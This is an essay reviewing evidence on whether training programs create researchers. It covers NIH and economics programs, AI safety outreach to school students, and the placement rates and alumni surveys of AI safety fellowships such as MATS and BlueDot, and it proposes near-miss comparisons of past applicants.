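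American data seem to show the opposite. Among junior scientists who applied for standard NIH research grants between 1990 and 2005, 623 narrowly missed and 561 narrowly succeeded. Among those who remained active in the NIH system, the two groups published about the same number of papers per person over the next ten years. But the near misses wrote more heavily cited papers. In the first five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers.

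This may not show that an early setback makes people work harder or choose better problems, because a near miss also raised the chance of permanently disappearing from the NIH system by about 12.6 percentage points. If the weaker scientists were more likely to give up, the average quality of those who remained would rise even if nobody improved.

Suppose there are 100 winners and 100 near misses, and half of each group are strong researchers. Of the strong researchers' papers, 20% become highly cited, compared with 10% of the others' papers. Everyone publishes the same number of papers, so the average is 15% in both groups. If rejection drives out 20 of the weaker near misses, the average among the remaining 80 rises to about 16%. The field has lost 20 people, but comparing the winners with the remaining near misses would make rejection look beneficial.

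The original analysis tried to correct for this by removing some of the least successful winners until both groups had the same dropout rate, and near misses still did better. However, *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, a large replication led from the Research on Research Institute in London, gives reason to doubt this correction. Rejected scientists may apply again only when their recent work has gone well, while winners apply again regardless. If so, removing a few weak winners cannot make the groups alike, because too few winners have equally strong recent work.

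The replication used 109,624 applications to six funders in Europe and North America. Among applicants who later applied again, near misses had a higher citation rate than narrow winners. The difference disappeared when the comparison included everyone near the cutoff, whether or not they reapplied. One of the paper's reviewers also pointed out that a single funder, in Austria, seemed to account for the setback effect.

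The Matthew effect held up better, though it was much smaller than in the Netherlands. Near the cutoff, 20% of funded applicants and 18% of unfunded ones later received another grant, a difference that could be due to chance. A statistical model of all applicants suggested that the effect arose mainly because winners were more likely to apply again. For an average applicant, it estimated a 36% chance of applying again within five years after a success and a 29% chance after a rejection. Winners' later proposals did not get better reviews.

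The two findings disagree less than they seem to, because they cover different outcomes and different people. The Dutch study followed the grants and jobs of everyone who had applied, while the setback result describes the papers of those who carried on. Rejection could reduce the number of active scientists and also raise the average quality of those who remain. For someone who wants a larger field, a rise in average quality would not make up for a drop in numbers.

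Selective training programs may discourage the people they reject in the same way. Bol and colleagues suggest an easy remedy, telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came. A fellowship that rejects hundreds of capable people could do this and also point them to other ways into the field.

### Research experience at university

Undergraduate research should be a good test of whether early training creates researchers, because students have not yet committed to a career, but most of the evidence is poor. In a 2015 review in *Science*, Marcia Linn and colleagues found that more than half of 60 studies relied on surveys or interviews in which students assessed their own experience. Students usually rate research placements highly, but those who ask to join a laboratory are often already thinking about graduate school.

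Better studies compare students with similar records. Kevin Eagan and colleagues followed 4,152 American students who had planned to study science or engineering, and matched those who joined a research program with similar students who did not. Those who joined were more likely to say in their last year that they planned to do graduate study in science or engineering. This is weak evidence about careers, because the study measured plans and the matched students may have been less keen on research to begin with.

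The Freshman Research Initiative at the University of Texas at Austin puts first-year students into research groups for up to three semesters. Stacia Rodenbusch and colleagues reported in 2016 that about 94% of students who completed all three semesters earned a science or mathematics degree, compared with 71% of matched students. Degrees earned are a much better measure than stated plans, but the 94% figure excludes students who tried research, disliked it and left the program early, so the gap probably overstates the effect.

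Undergraduate research may also help some students by showing them that they do not want to be researchers. This may save them several years and leave a doctoral place for someone keener, but a program that measures only increases in enrolment would count it as a failure.

### A summer program and a mentoring workshop in economics

Economics offers stronger evidence that a short program can bring people into a research field. Since the 1970s, the American Economic Association has run a summer program that prepares undergraduates, mostly from underrepresented minorities, for doctoral study. It teaches the mathematics, economic theory and statistics that doctoral programs expect, and introduces students to research.

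*Can a Summer Make a Difference?* (Becker, Rouse and Chen, 2016) compared participants in the American Economic Association's summer program with other applicants. Participants were over 40 percentage points more likely to enter a doctoral program in economics, 26 points more likely to complete a doctorate, and about 15 points more likely to ever hold an academic job related to economics. On these estimates, the program may account for about a fifth of the economics doctorates that members of minority groups earned in the United States over twenty years.

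These gaps are large for a single summer program. They probably overstate its effect, because places were not assigned at random and students who attended may have been better prepared or more certain that they wanted to be economists. But even if selection accounts for half of each gap, the program would still have produced about one additional doctorate for every eight participants. It addressed a specific obstacle for interested students, the mathematics needed for admission. The decline from 40 points to 15 shows that much of an effect on entry can disappear before people reach research jobs.

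CeMENT, another economics program, helps people who have already entered the field. The American Economic Association's committee on the status of women runs it as a two-day workshop where small groups of junior women academics discuss their research and careers with senior economists. More women applied than it could take, so from 2004 the organisers assigned places at random.

Francine Blau, Janet Currie and colleagues reported in 2010 that after five years, women in the first cohort who had received a place averaged three more publications and 0.4 more major federal grants than the control group. They were also 25 percentage points more likely to have published in a leading journal. A 2020 evaluation by Donna Ginther and colleagues found that women offered a place were more likely to stay in academia and more likely to have tenure at one of the world's top 30 or 50 economics departments.

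The trial is good evidence that a small amount of mentoring can help a researcher succeed. It cannot show whether mentoring persuades anyone to become a researcher, because every applicant already had an academic job. Mentoring can still enlarge a field by keeping people in it, since an economist who stays for another twenty years contributes at least as much as a new one who works for twenty. Helping a woman who attended the workshop earn tenure at a top department may not enlarge the field, because the department would probably have hired another economist otherwise.

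### Where the effects are large

Length seems to matter less than the NIH program might suggest. The economics summer program lasted weeks and appears to have had a large effect on entry, while CeMENT lasted two days and improved careers. *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, a 2023 paper on American research training, found that longer postdoctoral positions are not associated with better academic placements, though that may be partly because people who cannot find a permanent job stay on as postdocs. A short program can be enough when it removes one obstacle for people who are nearly ready. Teaching someone to do research from scratch takes longer, and no study here shows a ten-week program doing it.

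The NIH program, the economics summer program and CeMENT all put participants in contact with leading researchers, so this contact may well be important. But none of the studies of these programs varied mentor quality while keeping everything else the same. The NIH results come closest, because many non-attendees also trained in research, at less exceptional places. Azoulay and colleagues still could not separate the mentors' influence from that of talented peers, a well-known name or the freedom to choose a problem. Studies that simply compare postdocs with more and less eminent mentors have a further problem, because eminent scientists can choose the best applicants.

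In these studies, programs increased entry most when participants would otherwise have worked outside research. More than half of the NIH applicants who did not attend went straight into jobs outside research, so the program could change many people's careers. The Dutch applicants had recently earned doctorates, and most of those who were denied the grant stayed in academia anyway. A funder could learn a lot about a program's likely effect on entry by finding out what its rejected applicants are doing two years later.

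A good alternative career also makes people harder to attract and keep. *Physician-scientists in the United States at 2020* reports that about 300 doctors a year received NIH postdoctoral fellowships in the late 1980s and early 1990s, but only about 50 a year in the 2010s, largely because fewer applied. Among the associates of the Vietnam years, the share in research fell from 69% in their first jobs to 52% in their last, as many went back to treating patients.

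## What is known about AI safety outreach to school students?

Programs that introduce teenagers to AI safety usually present it as one topic among several. Most grew out of two overlapping communities. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, and many of its members think advanced AI is among the world's most important problems. The rationality community, centred on the online forum LessWrong, tries to improve how people reason and has long discussed the dangers of AI. The programs' organisers have published many satisfaction scores but very little evidence on whether the programs changed anyone's career. Their best study, which had a comparison group, gave disappointing results.

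### Who the programs admitted and what they offered

Students for High-Impact Charity (SHIC) reached the broadest range of students. Its course covered ethics, comparing charities, global poverty, animal welfare, climate change, careers and existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future), so AI can only have been a small part of it. In 2016 SHIC recruited 11 university students to set up groups in high schools, and none succeeded. It also asked school students to lead clubs. In 2018 it began sending paid instructors into classrooms, mostly in Vancouver, for a single visit of about 80 minutes or a longer course over several visits. These workshops reached 2,580 people that year (Bullock and Low, *SHIC Will Suspend Outreach Operations*, 2019). SHIC stopped running them in spring 2019.

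SPARC, a summer program in the San Francisco Bay Area, and its European offshoot ESPR chose a small number of very able students instead. *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers* (Shlegeris, 2020) describes them as recruiting people with evidence of scientific talent, such as good results in olympiads. SPARC teaches mathematics and rationality.

The most expensive program was the Atlas Fellowship. In 2022 it offered about 100 students aged 14 to 19 a free summer program and a $50,000 scholarship each. The scholarships alone would have cost about $5 million. The EA Forum's page on the *Atlas Fellowship* lists $5 million from Open Philanthropy and another $5 million from the Future Fund, the philanthropic fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Atlas cut the scholarship to $10,000 in its second year. Students spent 11 days on subjects such as reasoning, markets and mathematical modelling,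 and could choose a class on the risks of artificial general intelligence. Atlas announced in November 2023 that it was closing.

Non-Trivial and Leaf are still running, mostly online, and are now part of the same nonprofit. Non-Trivial helps teenagers carry out their own research projects. In 2026 it accepted 532 of 3,823 applicants to an introductory research program and 137 people to a summer fellowship. Its students can win awards from AI safety organisations, including MATS and BlueDot. Leaf began with residential programs in Britain and now teaches five-week courses, one of them called "Dilemmas and Dangers in AI". The other courses are about doing good through mathematics, history and biology. In winter 2026, Leaf enrolled 368 teenagers from 3,901 applicants.

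Online courses are much cheaper than Atlas was. Non-Trivial and Leaf put the cost of Non-Trivial's two 2026 programs at about $300,000, or roughly $550 per completion. Leaf's winter cohort cost about $35,000 to run, which implies about $110 per certificate before general overheads. Parents paid $45,000 in tuition, more than covering the running cost, although around 40% of students attended free.

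Closures and lost funding are weak evidence about whether these programs worked. Non-Trivial faced a funding gap after Good Ventures, a foundation that gives through Coefficient Giving, stopped supporting high school programs. When it announced its withdrawal from several areas in 2024, Good Ventures said the decision was "not reflective of the value of their work." Non-Trivial and Leaf have since secured several years of support from a new funder.

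### What SHIC's surveys and classes showed

SHIC surveyed students before and after its workshops in the first half of 2018, without a control group. Afterwards, students were much more likely to choose a charity that SHIC considered effective, but they may have been giving the answers they thought the instructors wanted. When SHIC emailed 662 students about three months later, only 58 started the survey. Of the 17 who named a charity they would like to support, six (35%) chose an effective one, compared with 0.3% of students before the workshops. If none of the other students would have named an effective charity, the share among all 662 would be 0.9%.

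SHIC cared most about whether students would continue. It sent several hundred invitations to advanced workshops, but only five students came to the first, and two of them came to the second.

Catherine Low, who managed SHIC, compiled a review of SHIC and similar projects in 2019. One contributor, Brenton Mayer, estimated that more than five years of full-time work had led three students to join university groups or change career. He thought this was poor compared with running a university group.

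The workshops may still have had an effect. SHIC never checked what its students went on to study, and the one-hour French visits changed what some girls enrolled in. SHIC asked busy teenagers to give up part of a weekend for another workshop, whereas the French students had to choose a university course anyway. Shlegeris argues that SHIC's approach was too short and poorly targeted, and that a few hours of talks to a random group of university students would have failed too.

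Low's own teaching offers some support for longer contact. Before SHIC sent instructors into schools, she taught a 16-hour course to 41 senior students at the New Zealand school where she worked. Two of them stayed visibly interested, and one switched from medicine to microbiology to work on global public health. Low thinks that probably neither would have become involved otherwise, and that knowing the students and being available afterwards made the difference. The two students are about 5% of the group, a much higher rate than in the workshops, but a teacher is also more likely than a visiting instructor to hear what former students are doing.

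An organiser could easily credit a programme with students who were already interested in its subject or would have found it anyway. Low's review describes four SHIC student leaders who had stayed in touch. Two were already interested in effective altruism when they found SHIC, and a third would probably have discovered it anyway. Only the fourth, who was considering a career in global health, was unlikely to have found it without SHIC.

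### The near-miss study at Leaf

The most informative evaluation covered Leaf's residential program in summer 2023. Three months after the program, Leaf worked with the researcher Michael Noetel to compare accepted applicants with those Leaf had narrowly rejected, adjusting for differences between the two groups. Leaf's *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots* (2024) calls this an experiment, but Leaf did not assign places at random. The study found some positive changes, but fewer than Leaf had hoped for given the cost. Leaf decided to stop prioritising residential programs.

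Leaf's public summary does not include the number of people compared or the size of the effects, so the study may have been too small to detect a moderate benefit. Three months is also too soon to see a change of career. But comparisons with near-miss applicants tend to overstate a program's benefits, so a weak result is discouraging.

Many applicants to this program may already have been familiar with effective altruism. *Empirical data on how teenagers hear about EA* (2023) reports that 36 of the 54 applicants who answered a question about it had already heard of it. Only 7% of applicants took part in the survey, and those who did may have been unusually interested.

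Leaf turned to online courses partly because they cost much less than its residential program and participants reported changing their plans about as often. This is a good reason to prefer the online courses, but it doesn't show that either program changes careers. In winter 2026, 82.5% of Leaf's students reported that their views on the most pressing global problems had shifted, and they rated the change in their career plans at 5.1 out of 10 on average. Leaf had no comparison group for these figures.

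### Counting successful alumni

Non-Trivial surveyed its past participants in 2024, and 164 of 454 (36%) replied. Some respondents had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, or helped write a report for the United Nations. These achievements are impressive for their age, but Non-Trivial's fellows average about 1560 out of 1600 on the SAT, so many would have done impressive things without the program. Non-Trivial acknowledges that its alumni need several more years before anyone can assess their contributions.

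By 2026, Non-Trivial and Leaf had traced more than 500 alumni and found over 40 with a post, fellowship or organising role at an EA or AI safety organisation. That is roughly 8%, surely a far higher share than among teenagers in general. But both programs select for altruism as well as ability, and the alumni counted include people who organise university groups or work on charitable giving. There was no comparison group either.

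A randomized trial could fix this, but nobody seems to have published one for either program. To detect a rise from 5% to 10% in the share of students who later work in AI safety, a trial would need about 430 people per group. Leaf offered about that many places in one 2026 cohort. The trial would also need a similar number of suitable applicants for Leaf to turn away, and Leaf invites rejected applicants to take its courses on their own. In winter 2026, 657 people completed a course on their own. A trial that kept this arrangement would measure only what discussion groups, feedback and other support add to the course material.

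The evidence on SPARC and ESPR is mostly people's impressions. In the discussion under Shlegeris's post, Ryan Carey could not think of anyone from SHIC or the European program who was working full-time on effective altruism, which suggested that fewer than 1% were. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that at least a couple of people at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had attended one of the programs Carey mentioned. Another commenter had looked at similar programs and was excited about the careers of a third of the participants, but admitted having had an incentive to be optimistic. In Bergal's 2023 survey of career influences, about 2% of respondents named ESPR and about 2% named Atlas.

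Some of the clearest effects were on the people doing the teaching. The Run to Better Days, an Australian charity relay in Low's review, gave talks to about 35,000 people, most of them high-school students. Its organisers knew of only two listeners who were strongly affected, both at university, but seven people who helped with the run pledged to give part of their income to effective charities. Aric Floyd, who presents videos about AI for 80,000 Hours, was teaching at Atlas when he met the colleague who later recruited him. A program for university students might have had the same effect on its staff without involving children.

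### Neel Nanda's route into AI safety

Neel Nanda, the best-known person to credit one of these programs, wrote in 2020 that ESPR had significantly increased his expected lifetime impact. His fuller account, in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, makes it hard to tell how much of his career depended on ESPR.

Nanda found LessWrong and effective altruism at 14, through an online novel called *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. He therefore already knew these ideas when he attended ESPR at 17 or 18, and his interest in them may have helped bring him there. At Cambridge he made friends in the effective altruism group and began to think that perhaps he should act on these ideas in his career. He still expected to go into finance, though, and thought of AI safety as "kind of weird and vague."

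A call with 80,000 Hours in his second year persuaded him to explore the field before he was sure he wanted to stay in it, and put him in touch with people doing the work. He later nearly took a job at the trading firm Jane Street, but chose a year of AI safety internships instead. The internships showed him that he could have a career in the field. Then Anthropic offered him a job, and he found a mentor and a kind of research that suited him. He thinks he was almost certain to stay from that point.

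ESPR may still have mattered a great deal. Nanda already knew some of the people 80,000 Hours introduced him to but had not felt able to contact them, and a summer school that encourages ambition could help with that. But if the later steps would have been enough on their own, ESPR had less effect on his career than on his teenage years. Bergal also says she partly cherry-picked the testimonials she published.

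### Objections to recruiting minors

Nanda himself finds outreach to school students "more ethically questionable" than outreach to university students, because school students are more impressionable, especially around people they respect. He knows people who had quite negative experiences at ESPR, mostly because of its rationality content. He argues that most teenagers never experience such strong and deliberate influence, and a week away from home with admired older people is very different from an ordinary school lesson. This is his answer to the argument that somebody will influence teenagers anyway, so people with good values might as well try.

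The risk of abuse is more serious. ESPR once accepted help from a man later credibly accused of serious abuse, and he invited a student under 18 to leave the camp early and join him at the Burning Man festival. Other staff stepped in, and the student had already decided not to go. The Center for Applied Rationality, which helped run ESPR, said it did not believe any students had been harmed but called its decision to let him assist "particularly unwise." In 2021 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) asked anyone planning such programs to tell its community health team, because working with school students carries extra risks. Online courses avoid some of the dangers of a residential camp, though adults can still contact students privately.

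Parents and students also need to know who is behind a program. SHIC mostly avoided the words "effective altruism", partly so that parents and teachers would not worry that it was recruiting for a movement, and partly to protect its own reputation and the movement's. One reader called this "mildly dishonest", and SHIC acknowledged that avoiding the term made related ideas harder for students to find. Avoiding it also made criticism harder for them to look up.

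After reviewing whether participants were forming their own views, Non-Trivial added more criticism of effective altruism to its curriculum, held events about that criticism, and stopped favouring particular causes in its prize rules. These changes are sensible, but Non-Trivial has not published a test of whether students now think more independently. It received no reports of harm from its introductory program in 2026, which is reassuring, though a student who has been unduly influenced may not recognise it.

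Critics also worry that selective programs recruit from too narrow a group. More than half of the Non-Trivial and Leaf alumni who reported a university attend an Ivy League or global top-ten institution. Among Non-Trivial's 2024 fellows who stated their ethnicity, only about 15% gave one other than Asian or white. However, the programs offer free places and have students from dozens of countries, and Non-Trivial has a fairly even balance of men and women. Leaf also uses puzzle tests, which may find able students whose schools have overlooked them. Privileged students can still be new to the field. Half of Leaf's winter 2026 students had seen nothing in the previous three months from effective altruism, 80,000 Hours or two similar sources, and only 6.4% had spent more than ten hours on such material.

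Shlegeris worries that students who commit to a cause too early will stop exploring. A teenager who stops doing mathematics for fun to study AI safety may become a worse thinker, and perhaps a worse researcher. Peter Hurford, who had thought a good deal about SHIC, raised the concern that students may be less committed than they seem. Good students like to please authority figures, so they may enthusiastically endorse views they don't hold strongly, and then lose interest during four years of college.

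Survey data cannot settle how often early interest lasts, because someone who was excited at 15 and had lost interest by 19 would probably not have answered. Shlegeris recalled that about two thirds of a small group of committed effective altruists had heard of the movement before they were 18. But in a much larger 2019 survey, the most engaged members had first heard of it at a median age of 22. David Moss, who analysed that survey, found that engagement was highest among people who had become involved at 20, and that those who joined at 17 were about as engaged as those who joined at 22 or 23.

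The most direct way to stop students settling on a field too early is to let them choose their own subject, as Non-Trivial does. Its fellows have worked on forecasting dengue fever, detecting plant diseases and diagnosing Alzheimer's from the way people walk. This treats 16-year-olds better than steering them towards AI safety would, but a funder who wants more alignment researchers should expect many of the program's best students to do something else.

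## What do the results of AI safety fellowships and courses show?

Leaf compared its teenage participants with applicants it had narrowly rejected. In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety audited 17 better-known programs for university students and graduates, including MATS, ARENA, SPAR, BlueDot and the fellowship run by the AI company Anthropic. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants, with similar people who never applied, or with a randomly chosen control group. The programs that discussed their counterfactual effect had only asked participants about it.

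Only two of the 17 gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and only two put caveats next to their headline figures. None had chosen its measures of success before a cohort started. Choosing them afterwards can favor flattering measures, even if nobody means to mislead.

The audit covered only what programs had made public. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times and had never shared the results. The funder may therefore know much more than everyone else, but outsiders can't check its methods and other programs can't learn from them. Programs with secure funding also have little reason to publish. AI Safety Camp, which has a small budget, was the only one of the 17 programs to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. However, in that assessment, *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Holton and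 Yagudin disclosed that the directors of their research firm were alumni of the camp. Kidd thinks the camp commissioned the assessment because its fundraising had gone badly.

The audit prompted at least one program to publish more. ML4Good, which was not among the 17, released an impact assessment it had previously used in a funding application. It reported its survey response rate and tried to estimate outcomes for alumni who did not reply. ML4Good chose its measures before it surveyed alumni but not before the bootcamps. It had no comparison group but said it would aim for one with its next cohort.

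### What the placement rates count

Most of the published figures are placement rates. They come from the programs already described, LASR Labs (a research program with 12 to 16 people in each cohort), and Talos (a European fellowship that helps people get AI policy jobs).

| Program | Published figure | People behind the figure |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2024 survey | 78% in alignment work | 72 of about 157 alumni |
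| MATS, call for summer 2026 applicants | About 80% in AI safety or security | Not stated |
| BlueDot, 2022 alignment course | 36% working roughly full-time on AI safety | All 342 people accepted |
| BlueDot, recent claim | 25% in "impactful roles" within six months | Not stated |
| LASR Labs | 90% have gone on to work in AI safety or security | Not stated |
| Talos | 70% of alumni | 58 of 83 |

The programs can't be ranked by these figures. LASR's 90% covers people who have "gone on to work" in the field, which could include someone who took a job and left after six months. The cohorts are also so small that one person shifts a cohort's rate by 6 to 8 percentage points. LASR published its figure in recruitment posts, and Talos published its own in an appeal for donations. Neither has released a full report on its results, though Talos did give the numbers behind its percentage.

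In *ARENA 4.0 Impact Report*, Li, JamesH and Fox (2024) used different measures of success for ARENA, the technical bootcamp. They judged it on whether it attracted strong participants, taught them machine learning skills, connected them to people in AI safety and sped up their move into the field, and they concluded that it had succeeded. A bootcamp could meet all four criteria with people who would have entered the field anyway. That would be reasonable for a program that aims to save people time, but it means that success by these criteria doesn't necessarily make the field larger.

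### The MATS alumni survey

MATS has published more about its results than most programs. In 2024 it surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts, which ran between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023, and 46% replied. Of the 72 respondents, 56 (78%) described their current work as alignment research. Of those 56, 35 (49% of all respondents) had a job or internship, and 21 were working independently. One respondent had been applying for AI safety positions for years and found living on short-term grants too stressful. It is fair to count independent researchers as part of the field, but 49% is the better measure of how many fellows found a stable post.

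The larger problem is that about 85 alumni did not reply. The true share working in alignment would be 36% if none of them did and 90% if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but alumni who had left the field were presumably less likely to answer a survey about their progress in it.

When MATS also asked what difference the fellowship had made, 78% of respondents (coincidentally the same percentage) said that a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. Those two answers should be reported separately, because an alumna who sees only a one-in-five chance that her paper would never have existed without MATS could choose "possibly". The most common kind of publication was a LessWrong post, which usually takes much less work than a conference paper.

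Thirty percent of alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend. The audit describes this as possibly the most significant finding in the survey, because people who would do a fellowship unpaid are the likeliest to have found their way into the field without it. That may be right, but people may also be willing to work unpaid because they highly value the mentor and the contacts, and they may value them so highly because they have no other way in. Respondents also answered after the fellowship, when they knew how it had turned out. The figure shows that many fellows were keen, but being keen would not have been enough to get them a research job.

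A few respondents described harm. One said that MATS had left them feeling out of place in the AI safety community and had slowed their involvement. Another said they would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, and was less than 70% sure that this was a good thing. This person would count as a success in any study of entry into the field.

It is also hard to say who works in AI safety. Three alumni of the early cohorts told MATS that they worked on AI capabilities, which means making AI more powerful. Two of them were at Anthropic, on teams that do the main training of its models, and one described the job as "alignment and pretraining". Readers may count that job as a success or a failure, depending on whether they think safety-minded staff improve an AI company or speed up a dangerous race.

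### Later figures for MATS and other fellowships

In a comment on the survey, MATS said it was also tracking where each of its alumni worked, mostly from public information. This is better than a survey because it doesn't depend on alumni replying. The later figures may be based on this tracking, but MATS did not explain its method when it published them. In its call for applications for summer 2026, MATS said that it had trained 446 fellows and that about 80% of its alumni worked in AI safety or security. In a notice about the same program to an academic mailing list, it applied the 80% only to people who had graduated before 2025. Its more recent figure of 75% covers everyone who took part before 2026. It makes sense to leave out recent graduates, who have had little time to find work, but a reader of the call for applications would have thought that the 80% included them.

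MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, yet its placement rate hardly changed. Admission standards may have little to do with who ends up in the field. Alternatively, jobs may have become harder to get, so the program needed stronger fellows to place the same share of them. The training may also have improved or got worse. Because all of these influences affect the placement rate, even many years of placement rates wouldn't show what the program contributed.

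For *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, Christopher Clay collected 647 LinkedIn profiles of people who had done one of nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI and Talos. About 80% seemed to still be working in AI safety. Clay calls this figure directional, since it came from quick work with AI tools and his own judgement of what counted as AI safety. The profiles also cover only a third to a half of all alumni, because many people never list a fellowship on LinkedIn. People who have left the field may see no reason to list one, and one reader of the analysis suggested that senior researchers may delete theirs to avoid unwanted messages.

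Clay's data are more useful for showing how often the programs share alumni. Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship, and 72 of them did so afterwards. At ERA, a research fellowship in Cambridge, a fifth of alumni went on to another fellowship. Two programs can therefore each count the same person as a placement. Someone who moves from one fellowship to the next also still appears to be in AI safety, although no employer has yet hired them. Doing several fellowships need not be a waste of time. One commenter, who had found that about 10% of each MATS cohort had done MATS before, compared this to students doing several internships before they graduate.

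### BlueDot's 2022 course

The most informative figures come from BlueDot's 2022 online alignment course, which accepted 342 of 450 applicants. The organisers asked every applicant for a CV, their experience in AI safety and their career plans. In early 2024 they looked each participant up online and sent out a survey. They judged that 18 of the 342 (5%) had been working on AI safety at the start of the course and that 123 (36%) were doing so roughly full-time by then.

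This is better evidence than most fellowships offer, because the organisers calculated their percentages from everyone they had accepted, including people who may have dropped out, and knew what people had planned beforehand. Of the 105 people who had moved into the field since the course began, 85 had already said they wanted to. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan, and the organisers believe most of them would not be in the field without the course. If the course made the difference only for those 20, it accounts for about 6 points of the 31-point rise.

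The 6-point estimate could be too low. Many people who say on an application that they want to work in AI safety never do, and the course may have helped some of the 85 persist. If a third of those 85 would otherwise have given up, the total effect would be about 14 points. The estimate could also be too high, because many people with no previous interest in AI safety started to think about it in the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and some of the 20 might have been among them.

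80,000 Hours roughly estimated that about one in ten of the BlueDot alumni now in the field are there because of BlueDot. The organisers' judgement about the 2022 course puts the share at up to 20 in 123, or about one in six. The figures are reassuringly close, but both are judgements, and the second comes from people who ran the course.

The organisers could have tested their judgement with the 108 people they had turned away, who had filled in the same application form. If 25% of those people now worked in AI safety, the course would look much less important than if 5% did. A fair comparison would have to adjust for the rejected applicants presumably being weaker on average. Most of them were presumably already interested in the field, as the participants were. Jamie Bernardi, who helped run the course, was therefore too pessimistic when he later wrote that "you'll never know the counterfactual"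 of what participants do next, because people take such courses when they are already interested.

BlueDot recently claimed that 25% of graduates get impactful roles within six months, but it did not define "impactful", give the number of graduates or explain its method. It has published less about its current courses than about an earlier one that cost £440 per student, although it has since raised $35 million and may well have the data.

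### Surveys of people already in the field

Another way to study programs is to ask people who have entered the field what brought them there. In Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey, 60% of respondents said that a program or organisation the funder supported was a major influence, though Bergal acknowledged that the sample was ad hoc.

The survey's main problem, which a better sample would not solve, is that it covered only people who already worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. It left out people who attended the same programs and then chose other careers. If 60% of the people who considered this work and decided against it had also been through a university group or a fellowship, attending one would have no connection with entering the field. To find out, the funder would have to survey those people too, who are harder to find, although programs have their names.

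Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024) used a comparison group to study EAGx events, which are regional conferences for people interested in effective altruism. They surveyed attendees and nonattendees and compared how much each group changed over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if attendees went from 4 hours of volunteering a week to 7, and nonattendees went from 2 to 4, the estimated effect would be 3 − 2 = 1 hour a week.

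This method removes existing differences that would have stayed the same, but not differences in how people would have changed without the conference. Someone who registers for a conference may be about to get more involved anyway. EAGx conferences have an admissions process, so Fodor and Tidmarsh could have compared accepted applicants with rejected ones, who had also decided to register, but they did not.

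### The proposal for a near-miss study

The audit proposed that AI safety programs run a regression discontinuity study on their old applications. Each program would take its past application scores and look up who was working full-time on AI safety eighteen months after the admission decision. Publications would be a second measure. Both are usually visible online, so the study would not need a survey. Most cohorts are too small to study alone, so the programs would have to pool their data. If they couldn't, each could still publish a simple comparison between the people it accepted and those it narrowly rejected.

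A program with many small cohorts might be able to compare its participants with rejected interviewees on its own. Each ML4Good bootcamp receives 130 to 150 applications, interviews about 40 people and accepts about 20. With around 12 bootcamps a year, there are roughly 240 participants and 240 rejected interviewees annually. A comparison of groups that size could detect a rise from 20% to about 31% in the share who later work in the field. It would probably make the bootcamps look more effective than they are, because many of the rejected interviewees would not have come close to being accepted, but it would still be far more informative than a placement rate.

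A reader who had hired technical staff for a large company warned that assessors often give applications the same score for different reasons, and that standards drift as panels change. Drift makes it misleading to compare a 7 from 2023 with a 7 from 2026, so the analysis should compare people only within the same round. Disagreement between assessors is less of a problem and may even help, because accepted and rejected applicants will be more alike if luck decides which side of the cutoff they fall on.

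Someone who works with ML4Good pointed out that some programs have no fixed number of places and accept everyone who reaches a certain standard, so a strong applicant pool leads to a larger cohort. The design still works as long as staff set the standard before they see the scores.

Programs would also need applicants' permission, or another legal basis, to use data from admissions decisions for research. For future rounds, a tick box on the application form would be enough.

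A more serious worry is that a program could run the study privately and publish it only if the result was good. One commenter, used to the standards of global health research, noted that MATS could do this by running the whole analysis in-house with an AI model. The commenter and others suggested the usual safeguards, which are to publish the definitions and analysis plan in advance and to hide which applicants were admitted from the person judging whether they work in AI safety.

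### Speed, mentors and the shortage of time

Kidd's main reply was that MATS aims chiefly to get the most talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, not to change whether they enter the field, and so deliberately picks the strongest applicants. If they had a better option, such as an immediate job offer, they would presumably take it. Speeding up entry is a reasonable goal, and a high rate of eventual entry among rejected applicants would count less against a program that pursues it. But fellows' choice of MATS shows only that they expect to gain something from it, not whether it saves them two months or two years.

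A near-miss study can also measure whether a program speeds up careers, by comparing how long applicants in the two groups took to find a first full-time post. There is little published evidence on this so far. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. These percentages may understate the effect, because fellows who believe their paper would never have existed without MATS can't say how much sooner it appeared. Publications are also a poor measure of how soon someone starts a career.

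Kidd's other objections were mostly to a randomized trial, which another commenter had suggested. Mentors, not MATS staff, choose the fellows, and they are unpaid volunteers who want to work only with the best people. Good mentors seem to be much scarcer than good fellows, so Kidd regards mentors as the program's main clients and doesn't want to waste their time on people they would not have picked. He also expects general AI, capable of most human work, within a few years, so he thinks making a cohort slightly worse for an experiment would be a real loss. The most important results, such as new organisations, also take another 6 to 18 months to appear.

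These objections don't apply to a study of past cohorts, as the audit points out. Such a study would not randomise anyone, give a mentor an unwanted fellow or make any cohort worse. For most past cohorts, the wait of 6 to 18 months is already over. Applicants whom MATS turned down in summer 2022 have had four years to enter the field or do something else. Because mentors rank applicants separately, the study could compare the lowest-ranked applicant each mentor accepted with the highest-ranked one that mentor turned down. With three cohorts of about 100 such pairs each, it could detect a rise from 50% to about 61% in the share working in the field.

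Kidd also doubted that the answer would change much. He thought a trial might help people compare fellowships with other ways to spend money on AI safety, but that most of those already had plenty of funding. The commenter who proposed the trial thought it would help improve the program. It might show, for instance, that fellows get more jobs but no better ones, or that fewer of them go to work on AI capabilities. Kidd said he would welcome some kinds of evidence, including anything that helped mentors choose better and a database of everyone in AI safety that showed how they entered the field. He said MATS was working on an updated analysis of its impact.

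Another, more dismissive commenter thought that the programs obviously work, or at worst do no harm, and that the money would be better spent on a good manager with a short-term target. A study would test whether the programs work. The MATS alumnus who became less involved after the fellowship is slight evidence against the claim that they do no harm.

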